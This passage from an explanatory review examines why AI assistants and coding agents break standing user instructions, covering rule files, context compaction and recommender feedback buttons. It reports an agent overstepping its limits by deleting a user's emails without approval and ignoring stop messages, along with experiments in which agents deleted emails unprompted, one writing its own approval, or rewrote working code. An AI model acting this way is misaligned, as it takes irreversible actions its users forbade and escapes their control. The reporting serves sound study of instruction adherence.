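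This answers the objection as long as researchers keep to it. Mittal also suggests that the task crowds the rule out of the model's internal state, much as a demanding task leaves people less attention for monitoring. Zhang and colleagues write of a model's spare reasoning capacity. Both inferred these mechanisms from the models' answers, without examining the models' internal workings. The analogy with human memory fits better when an assistant has to search a memory store, because a request can then fail to retrieve an instruction, much as a cue can fail to bring an intention to mind.

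Research on people predicted the models' results fairly well. It predicts that a cue is easier to act on when it fits the current task, and models did best when the trigger repeated the rule's words. It also predicts that time-based errands are harder than event-based ones. Without extra agents, the models in PM-Bench did worse when they had to check the clock than when the scene contained the cue. Competing work should also cause failures, and it did on overloaded triggers, where the user added another request. GPT-4.1's success rate halved on these, although GPT-5.2 with high reasoning lost only 7 points.

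Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3 solve a competition maths problem between the constraint and the trigger. It gave the later warning in about 76% of cases after solutions of around 3,000 tokens and in about 40% after the longest, at around 50,000. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave the warning in 47% of cases when it had solved the problem and 38% when it had failed. They see this as a sign that hard problems use up capacity. But unlike a person doing two things at once, Qwen3 had finished the maths before the trigger came. The failed solutions may also have been longer within that range, which could explain the difference.

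Holding an intention in mind often slows people's other work, but that experiment found no comparable effect in Qwen3. The model solved 89% of the maths problems with a constraint earlier in the conversation and 91% without one, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Mittal did find such an effect, but those models had to apply the formatting rule to the same answer as well as keep it in mind.

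Like people, models also act on intentions that no longer apply. GPT-5.2 often warned about problems that the user had already solved. When Bei and colleagues stopped their system from removing completed one-off errands, false alarms increased with both Claude models they tested.

There is less evidence on reminders and plans. Reminders help people most with long lists, provided they name both the cue and the action. Mittal's closing reminder named neither, so its weak effect with several rules doesn't contradict that finding. None of these studies compared an instruction such as "leave out peanuts" with an if-then version of the same rule. Zhao and Wu's records pair a trigger with an action, but they also track status and prompt the agent to check hidden sources, so the improvement can't be credited to the plan's wording.

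## Rules that are loaded in every session and still broken

ChatGPT loads a user's custom instructions, and coding agents load their rule files, without having to search for them, but users find that assistants break these rules too.

### A ban on the em dash

During 2025, many readers came to see frequent em dashes as a sign that AI had written a text. Some ChatGPT users banned them in their custom instructions, but ChatGPT kept using them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025 (the date given by Digital Trends), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when given such a ban.

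OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 two days earlier. *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the model as "better at adhering to custom instructions" and gives an example in which a user asks for six-word replies and then for travel advice. GPT-5 suggests Japan in exactly six words but then adds several more sentences, while GPT-5.1 stops after six words. The announcement doesn't mention em dashes, and GPT-5.1's sample replies contain them.

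Heise online's *Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI made a more modest claim than Altman, saying that ChatGPT was better at avoiding em dashes when users ask for this in custom instructions. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write an apology for ruining the em dash, and the apology contained one. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* adds that users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT using em dashes despite their instructions not to. ChatGPT continued to use em dashes as before for users who hadn't given it such an instruction.

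Neither Altman's post nor the GPT-5.1 announcement explains why the ban had failed, what OpenAI changed or how often ChatGPT still broke the rule. The same release may have helped by applying new custom instructions to conversations that were already open. Until then, they applied only to conversations started afterwards, so a user who added the ban and went back to an open chat would have seen more em dashes because the model had never received the ban. That limit can't explain failures in new chats.

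OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, and OpenAI promoted it as more personalised and less prone to gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The reports from November 2025 therefore don't show how well the ban holds in late 2026. Users can check by searching a few weeks of answers for the character.

The likeliest explanation for the original failure is a habit from training that outweighed the instruction. This is an inference from how language models work. A model picks each token according to probabilities, and training has made the em dash probable at many points in a text. Engadget suggests that the mark may be common in the training material and that trainers may not have discouraged it. The ban makes an em dash less likely, but it has to work at every point where one would fit. If a reply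 has *n* such points and the model still uses an em dash at each with probability ε, then

P(at least one em dash) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a reply has 20 places where an em dash could go, and the ban lowers the probability of one appearing at each place from 30% to 2%. The average number of em dashes per reply falls from six to 0.4, which is a large improvement. But a third of replies still contain at least one, so it looks to the user as if the ban doesn't work.

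Mittal found that extra work barely weakened rules against commas. That fits this account poorly, since commas are an even stronger habit. However, the ban was part of the request itself. A direct test would use one model's custom instructions to ban both punctuation marks it uses often and marks it uses rarely.

### How coding agents receive their rules

Coding agents offer better evidence, because their rule files and the code they write are often public. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts the contents of CLAUDE.md in a user message directly after the system prompt. An introduction tells the model that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written".

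OpenAI's Codex CLI puts AGENTS.md in the same kind of message, inside a tag named INSTRUCTIONS, without the emphatic wording. Both agents also load a personal file that applies to all of a user's projects, and place it before the project's file. Neither agent loads the project's code this way. Code enters the model's context only after the agent uses a tool to open the file.

Once loaded, the rules stay in the prompt throughout the agent's work, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026). But a rule in the wrong file may never be loaded. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) explains that Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md by default, and that it reads a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder only when it works with files in that folder.

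### Rules that agents always or never follow

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents follow these files in practice. The study matched each of 621 versions of rule files from public projects to the changes that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while that version was in force. The data cover 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) in 268 repositories (folders that hold a project's code and its history).

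One language model extracted the rules, and another wrote a small program to check each of them. The researchers kept 2,053 of the 14,902 candidates. Some of the rejected rules were too vague. Others, such as "run the linter" (a linter checks code for errors and style), leave no trace in the finished code. For many of the rest, the model couldn't write a program that met the researchers' standard, or no commit touched the relevant kind of file. The study therefore provides little evidence about rules of conduct such as "ask before deleting files".

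On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. But they followed 54.4% of the rules every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time.

Small numbers account for part of this split. The median rule applied to three commits, and 540 rules applied to just one, where the only possible results are 0% and 100%. But suppose that agents followed every rule with the same probability *p*, independently each time. After *n* commits, the share of rules at one of the two extremes would be

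*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 5, the chance that a rule is always followed or always broken is about 9%. Among the rules that actually applied to at least five commits, 86% were at one of these extremes. Either some rules are much easier for agents to follow than others, or the method makes them look that way.

Some of the recorded violations come from the checking method. The checking programs read whole files, not just the lines the agent changed, so one old violation can count against the agent in every commit that touches the file. When Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the programs by hand, only 71.3% tested what the rule required. The most common error was to treat an example in the rule as a literal requirement, which records violations by agents that followed the rule. Many programs erred the other way and passed a commit whenever they found nothing to check. The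 researchers tried to filter out these empty passes, but they couldn't determine which of the two biases was larger.

The data also include no commits made without a rule file for comparison, so an agent that would have named its variables in the required style anyway appears to follow the rule. If training habits are as strong as the em dash case suggests, they should produce this kind of split, with near-perfect compliance where the rule matches the habit and frequent failure where it doesn't. But these data can't test that idea without a record of what the agents would have written unprompted.

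The results also varied by type of rule. This table shows seven of the 18 types:

| Type of rule | Rules checked | Average compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the program | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Implementation details, such as naming | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
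| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process, such as commit messages | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

When Voria and colleagues excluded rules with few commits, only the difference between implementation details and testing remained. They tentatively suggest that teams enforce process rules with project tools, outside the model.

Copilot followed its rules more often (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%). Its lead over Claude Code persisted with more commits per rule, but its lead over Codex, which rests on only 117 Codex rules, did not. The agents worked on different projects under different rules, so even the gap between Copilot and Claude Code may reflect what the rules required rather than how well each agent follows instructions.

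### One rule in 1,650 sessions

McMillan avoided most of these problems by choosing a rule that no agent would follow by chance. The rule required Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without a rule file, the agent wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so any compliance in the other sessions must have come from the rule.

Anthropic's documentation, which dos Santos and colleagues quote, advises users to keep CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. It also warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. McMillan tested both points, as well as the rule's position and the number of rule files. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

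| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position in a 250-line file, from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files: one, two or four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file: absent or present | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was large enough to distinguish from chance. For length and contradiction, the evidence favours no effect. For position and the number of files, the data rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points. It is surprising that the contradictory rule made no difference, because it banned ordinary comments inside functions. Anthropic's advice may still be sound for files much longer than 500 lines, or for contradictions within a single file.

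The task made much more difference. The agent added the comment to more than 80% of functions when it had to write only one or two, 71% when building an analytics dashboard, and 45% when reworking an existing sidebar. The last two tasks involved similar numbers of functions but differed in many other ways, so McMillan doesn't conclude that changing old code is harder than writing new code.

Compliance also fell as the agent wrote more code in a session. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, where the odds are the probability of adding the comment divided by the probability of leaving it out:

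odds after *k* more functions = initial odds × 0.944ᵏ

If compliance starts at 70%, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Ten functions later they are 1.31, which corresponds to 57%.

McMillan hadn't planned to test for this decline and noticed it while analysing the data. It varied by task and by type of file. The odds of compliance fell by 17% per function on the dashboard and by 4.5% on the sidebar, while a task that added a login system showed no steady decline. In the dashboard's component files, which hold reusable parts of the page, compliance dropped from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, but it stayed high in the files for whole pages and layouts.

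The agent left out the comment at least once in about two-thirds of the sessions, typically for the first time at the fourth function. It hadn't simply lost the rule, because it still added the comment to 55% of the functions after the first omission. In a tenth of the sessions it explicitly acknowledged the rule, then broke it in 28% of the functions. Knowing the rule didn't ensure that the agent followed it, just as assistants could recall preferences but didn't use them.

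Measured compliance also depends on what researchers count. Sonnet followed the rule in about 64% of functions but broke it in two-thirds of sessions. Voria and colleagues gave each commit a single verdict, so a rule that an agent follows in most places can look like one it never follows.

The absolute compliance rates probably don't apply to other models. With the same rule file and tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 complied on 55% of functions, compared with 68% for Sonnet. Opus 4.7 complied on 82%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, and in some sessions it asked a question and wrote no code.

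### Asking for something else in between

Some users believe that an agent drops earlier constraints when it rewrites a file for another purpose. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) reports this explanation from published accounts by people who build software with AI. One of them had required the program to store amounts of money as whole numbers, but a later rewrite undid this.

To test whether an unrelated request is enough to displace a constraint, Sato held the same short conversation ten times each with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5:

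1. Ask for a small shopping-cart program.
2. Require it to store and calculate all amounts in whole cents.
3. Ask for a function that returns the three most expensive items.
4. Ask for the complete program.

The constraint survived in all 15 trials that Sato could judge. Of the other five, two had faulty records, and in one ChatGPT had failed to apply the constraint at the second step. In the remaining two, Claude said at the end that the constraint still held but didn't show the code. In seven of the 15 successful trials, the model had rewritten the entire program at the third step, the operation users blamed. Sato then ran ten more trials with an explicit request to restructure the program, and the constraint survived in all eight usable trials.

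With so few trials, occasional losses remain possible. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives 18% for the 15 trials and 31% for the eight. Sato also lists ways the test was easier than real projects: the conversation was short, the program fitted in one file that the user could see, and the constraint was stated in a separate message.

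The existing code probably helped too. The program already used whole cents after the second step, so a model could preserve the constraint by copying that code, without consulting the instruction. A rule such as "never suggest peanuts" has no such support, because a new recipe doesn't build on the last one. The experiment makes it unlikely that one unrelated request usually makes a model stop following a rule, but it doesn't explain why compliance fell during McMillan's longer tasks.

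### Following a rule that is out of date

Agents can also go wrong by following a rule file that is out of date. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. For 13 days after the company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a widely used programming library, one of its files for agents still described the dashboard as a React 18 project.

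Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to test what agents do when the rule file requires one convention and all the existing code uses another. For example, the file might contain "Use print() for progress messages" while the code used Python's logging tools. Each project came with a request for a new feature that required four or five choices between conflicting conventions. They used 16 pairs of conventions and reversed each pair in about half of the projects where it appeared, so that a model's own preferences wouldn't decide the overall result.

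They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. In half the runs, they added one sentence to the user's personal file. The sentence told the agent that when documentation and code disagree, it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list every inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the outdated file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
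| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Choices that matched the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that matched the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict but followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed the existing files that used logging and said they violated CLAUDE.md. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. With the sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, all tests passed, and both reported the conflicts in every run.

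This is much better compliance than Voria and colleagues found, even though the existing code set a contrary example. But the conditions were also easier, because the projects were small, every rule bore directly on the requested feature, and a model could adopt most of the conventions equally well in either direction. Rules about money and configuration were the only ones that Claude Code followed in fewer than half of its choices. A strong preference from training could explain this, because the file required the preferred convention in only about half of the projects, but Xu and Wu don't establish the cause.

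They attribute the agents' general behaviour to the rule file arriving as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The success of the sentence fits this explanation. It also fits a simpler one, in which the agents had no guidance on which source to prefer and followed the first explicit guidance they received. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to deliver the same rules as tool output and see whether agents still followed them.

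The sentence is itself a standing instruction, and both agents followed it in about nine choices out of ten. It names both a situation and an action, like the if-then plans that help people carry out their intentions, though Xu and Wu didn't test a version without the situation.

They also tested only projects in which the file was outdated. A team might instead change the file first, adding "use logging" because it wants to move away from print. An agent would probably keep writing print to match the old code. To follow the team's wishes in both cases, the agent would have to find out whether the file or the code changed last, and whether the team meant the newer one to replace the other.

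## An inbox deleted after the instruction was summarised away

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, after Yue had told it to wait for approval. The agent had apparently lost this instruction from its context window, unlike the coding agents described so far, which broke rules that were still in theirs.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that ran on Yue's Mac mini and took messages from her phone. Yue told it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). She wrote in a post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

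On the real inbox, the agent ran one deletion command after another and labelled one "Nuclear option". At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central.

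Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary, and that the summary left out her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page also attributes this explanation to her. The screenshot she posted shows the commands and her messages but not the summary, so outsiders can't check whether the instruction was missing. She said another possible factor was an instruction to "be proactive" that she might have missed when, before the incident, she deleted all the ones she could find in OpenClaw's files.

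### Why the agent ignored the messages to stop

The agent ignored messages that Yue sent while it was deleting the inbox, which compaction can't explain. Most likely, the model hadn't received them yet. By default, OpenClaw collected messages that arrived during a run and delivered them together once the run ended, according to a copy of its documentation from April 2026 kept in a project called openskynet.

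Users could halt a run immediately with a stop word, but only if the message contained nothing else. Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the software's tests listed six such words, including "stop", "abort" and "wait". None of Yue's messages was one of those words alone. Just after the incident, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop phrases in version 2026.2.24. By June, it had also changed the default so that new messages reach the agent during a run if the agent can accept them.

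Yue may have been using other settings, so this is an inference. If it is right, her messages failed at the delivery stage, like a stored rule that a search doesn't return.

### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe a process that most popular agents share:

1. The agent keeps a history of the user's messages, the model's answers and the results of its tools, and sends this history to the model at every step.
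2. When the history gets too long, the agent asks a model to summarise it.
3. The summary replaces the history. The old text may stay on disk, but the model no longer receives it.
4. At the next compaction, the model summarises the first summary together with everything that has happened since.

OpenClaw's *Compaction* adds that OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact and summarises only older ones. An instruction given at the start of a long job is one of the oldest messages, so it will probably survive only if the summary includes it.

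After compaction, the model answers the next message using a summary of the history instead of the full history. The agent has to write that summary before the next message arrives, so it can't check which details the message will make important. It could write a new summary of the full history for every message, but Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5 and a history of 800,000 tokens, each one would cost 13 dollars and take about 26 minutes.

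Summaries also barely get longer as the history grows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using OpenClaw's summary prompt. On one set of agent tasks, a history of 10,000 tokens produced a summary of about 530 tokens, and a history of 100,000 tokens produced one of about 630.

In a short summary, the model has to choose between recording the state of the work and recording the rules for doing it. Anthropic's default prompt asks for whatever would help to continue the task, such as its state and the next steps, and doesn't mention rules. OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, but models often leave the rules out. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model writes down what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the rules.

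They also point out that an agent can recover much of the task from its own files. A half-finished program shows what the user wants built, but not that the user wants to approve each change.

### Repeating the incident in a test inbox

Wang and colleagues modelled an experiment on Yue's case. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which to delete, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and compaction took place at 100,000. The agent's deletion tool required no approval, so the rule was the only safeguard against premature deletion.

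They ran the task with 20 random seeds up to the point of compaction. They then resumed each run with five different messages, such as "Keep going" and "Continue", none of which authorised a deletion. This gave 100 sessions:

| | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

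In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the summary had left out the rule. In one of those 28, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions, and the agent deleted ten emails.

The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule and 28 of the 75 (37%) where it didn't. The difference supports Yue's explanation, though it can't confirm what happened in her inbox. Losing the rule didn't always lead to deletions, since the agent still only made suggestions in most sessions without it.

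The numbers are less precise than 100 sessions would suggest, because each group of five shares a summary. The zero rate before compaction comes from only 20 separate runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. No comparison group continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the increase could come from the agent being further into the job.

### Breaking a rule that had just been repeated

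For the 13% result, Wang and colleagues added the rule to the first message after compaction, so the agent had received it. In one session, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked the user to confirm while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

Before compaction, the agent had obeyed the same rule even when it was tens of thousands of tokens back, so distance alone doesn't explain these failures. The summary may have described the task as deletion, which conflicts with the rule. Compaction also removed the record of the agent making suggestions and then waiting, a pattern it might otherwise have continued. The agent could also have taken "Keep going" as the permission required by "don't act until I tell you to". The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

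Another test by Wang and colleagues suggests that a restated rule works very well for a single reply. They gave gpt-oss-120b requests that tested six rules, such as not sending emails on the user's behalf, and let it answer freely or use tools:

| What the model received before the request | Replies that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, without the rule | 28% |
| Full history, including the rule | 73% |
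| Summary of the history that included the rule | 32% |
| Summary, then the rule itself | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model followed the user's rules hardly more often than if the user had never stated them. When a rule came right after the summary, the model almost always followed it.

Rare failures add up over a long session, just as occasional em dashes do in a long reply. If the agent breaks the rule in 0.3% of its turns, independently, the chance of at least one violation in 50 turns is 14%. The near match with 13% is a coincidence, since the inbox sessions varied in length, but the calculation shows how a model can look reliable in tests of single replies and still delete a user's emails in a long session.

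### How often summaries lose rules

Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, ConPact, to measure how often rules survive compaction. They added 15 rules, one at a time, to the start of long histories from three kinds of work. On average, only 17% of the rules survived.

That average covers very different results. It includes two methods that shorten text without asking a language model for a summary, and these kept almost nothing. Without them, the average is about 23%. The table shows four of the others:

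| Model and prompt | Agent tasks with tools | Online research | Long chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini usually did better, even though it had longer histories to summarise. With OpenClaw's prompt, it kept nearly every rule in the research tasks, so rules can survive compaction. The long chats are an extreme case because each joins an average of 128 separate conversations.

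Rules survived more often when they came late in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of rules placed at the start of an agent task survived, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Repeating a rule or calling it important also helped, but neither guaranteed that it would survive.

Changing the summary prompt had a limited effect. Adding an explicit request to preserve every lasting rule to Anthropic's prompt raised gpt-oss-120b's result in the long chats from 1.3% to 24.8%. A separate small model did much better by reading each user message as it arrived and copying lasting rules to a list, which the system added to the prompt after the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules in the three settings.

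### Rules of conduct and descriptions of the product

Salle and colleagues tested newer models on tasks that take hours. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. The task prompt stated the rules once, at the start. These are the average results for each summary:

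| Model | Rules missing, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The figures count all the rules missing from a summary, including those lost in earlier compactions. Across the models, the first summary lacked 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary has dropped a rule, the next one has nothing to restore it from. The GPT models went through more compactions than Claude, which raises their averages, but even their first summaries lacked more than one rule.

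Constraints survived more often in sessions with real users. Salle and colleagues used a language model to find 269 constraints, across 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, that still applied when compaction happened. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or 75.5% according to a second, stricter model.

Summaries dropped rules like Yue's about six times as often as they dropped constraints on what to build. They lost 36% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of limits on what the agent could change, compared with 6% of constraints that described the product.

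The 81% is probably a better guide to current coding agents than ConPact's 17%, because the constraints came from the users' own work and the judge accepted a summary that clearly implied a constraint without stating it. But the 36% is more relevant to a user who only wants the agent to ask first.

It is less clear how often losing a rule leads to a violation. In the real sessions, agents later violated 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%), a difference that could be due to chance. Another 24 dropped rules never came up again. In the program-building tasks, 10 of the 12 Claude runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, when the rules were still in the context window.

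### The same loss between sessions

A memory store can lose an instruction in the same way if the system writes the store as a summary, as ChatGPT does with its current memory. If *C*(*H*) now stands for a summary of past sessions, the model answers a new query *q* from [*C*(*H*) ‖ *q*], and the software again has to write the summary before it knows the query. Each time the software builds a new summary from the last one, it could drop the peanut rule, or remove a condition from it as some memory software does.

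Memory software, however, writes summaries to describe the user rather than to finish a job, so it may keep "never suggest peanuts" more reliably. In ConPact, preferences tended to survive more often than instructions about how to work. None of these experiments tested memory between sessions.

An instruction like Yue's may be less likely to be kept in lasting memory. "Don't action until I tell you to" sounds like part of one job, so software could be correct to leave it out. A user who wants every later session to require approval has to say so.

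OpenClaw connects the two kinds of memory by reminding the agent, before compaction, to save important notes to memory files. A rule left out of the summary can therefore survive if the model recognises it as important. After the incident, Yue's agent apologised and told her that it had saved a "hard rule" to show its plan and get approval before acting. If OpenClaw loads that rule word for word in later sessions, the rule no longer depends on a summary. Unless an approval step outside the model blocked the deletion, the agent could still break the rule, as happened in the 13 sessions where the rule had just been repeated.

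## How recommender systems treat "not interested"

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts each person sees, let users reject things long before AI assistants did. YouTube, for example, offers "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" in a menu beside each video. People who click these usually want to affect later visits too, so the click resembles a standing instruction. Yue's agent apparently lost her instruction in a summary, but a recommender can keep an exact record of a click and still show the user similar items, because the click is only one of many things that determine its choice.

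### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

In 2022, Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, published *Does this button work?*, an experiment testing these buttons with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension and agreed to share data. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos.

The extension assigned the volunteers to groups at random, and the group determined what the button sent to YouTube. In four groups, the button sent "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a control group it sent nothing, which showed what YouTube would have recommended without that feedback to people who had rejected a video. A sixth group didn't get the button.

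According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 6,147 volunteers used the button to reject 30,314 videos between December 2021 and June 2022. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs and marked a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. A model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the roughly 163 million remaining pairs.

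Mozilla then compared each group's rate of bad recommendations with the control group's:

share prevented = 1 − (rate with the button / rate in the control group)

"Not interested" prevented 11% of bad recommendations, "Dislike" 12%, removing a video from the watch history 29% and "Don't recommend channel" 43%. Tubefilter (2022) reports some of the underlying rates of bad recommendations, including 39% in the control group and 35% for "Not interested". These rates are high because the assistants mostly judged pairs that Mozilla's model had selected, many of which were likely to be bad. For all recommendations to the control group, the model's estimate was about 2.3%.

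Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* points out that users might see the two more effective controls as specific instructions and the other two as expressions of taste. "Don't recommend channel" is the clearest instruction, and Mozilla could check directly whether YouTube followed it. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the group that had used the control, so about a quarter of the unwanted videos still got through. Some users may have returned to the channel through a search, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

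YouTube's spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable answer to part of Mozilla's audit, which counted a similar video from another channel as a failure. Mozilla itself conceded that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic permanently. But her answer doesn't explain why YouTube kept recommending channels that users had rejected by name.

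### The same buttons pressed forty times

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, obtained a much better result for "Not interested". In August 2022, they ran 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then used one method 40 times to try to get rid of the subject. An account assigned to "Not interested", for example, clicked it on the first video about the subject on its homepage and then reloaded the page.

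| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Reduction of the subject on the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% on recommended videos, 45% on videos already watched |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |

The columns measure different things because Mozilla compared groups of people, while Liu and colleagues compared each account's homepage before and after the clicks. They also sampled only 50 recommendations for each combination of subject and method.

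Where the recommendations appear explains some of the difference. The 88% figure excludes the list beside a playing video, where none of the methods significantly reduced videos on the subject, while Mozilla's figures include it. But Mozilla found the controls only slightly more effective on the homepage than in that list, so placement can't explain most of the gap. The length of the studies probably can't either. The automated accounts ran for less than six hours on average and Mozilla followed people for weeks, but the controls' effectiveness in Mozilla's data hardly changed over time.

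The more likely causes are repetition and what users did after rejecting videos. Mozilla's volunteers rejected an average of five videos each, on any subject, and could keep watching similar ones. The automated accounts rejected up to 40 videos on a single subject and then watched nothing more about it. Neither study varied the number of clicks, so they don't show how much a single click achieves under ideal conditions.

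Accounts that used "Don't recommend channel" saw almost no more videos from the channels they had rejected, but other channels on the same subject still filled 16% to 24% of their homepages. "Not interested" also reduced videos from channels that the account had never rejected, so it would have worked better for someone who wanted to avoid a whole subject. But in a survey by Liu and colleagues, users of "Don't recommend channel" rated its effectiveness at 4.1 out of 5 on average, while users of "Not interested" rated it at 3.4.

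### Watching a rejected subject again

In a newer audit of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a user starts watching a rejected subject again. They copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts so that they could try different actions from the same starting point.

In the first test, the original account had watched cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested", about the same as for accounts that had never shown any interest. The accounts in the main experiment watched each video on the subject before rejecting it, so a click can outweigh earlier viewing.

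Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts stop rejecting the subject and start watching it again. They counted a relapse if such an account got significantly more videos on the subject than one that was still rejecting it. Among accounts that had only skipped the videos, cooking relapsed in all five runs, fitness in four and sports betting in two. Accounts that had used "Not interested" relapsed less often, but some still did.

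Whether a relapse is a fault depends on what the user meant. Someone who was tired of cooking videos may be glad to have them back, but someone who is trying to stop gambling needs the rejection to hold even if they give in and watch a betting video. TikTok's system responds to the viewing either way, although watching one video is weak evidence that the user has withdrawn the rejection.

Audits like these go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got significantly different results. Watching a video had the strongest influence on the feed, and TikTok may have ignored explicit actions in some tests. YouTube has also changed since 2022. In December 2025, it was testing a button that combines "Dislike" and "Not interested" on Shorts, its short videos, according to Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the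 Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025).

### Few clicks, and no stated scope

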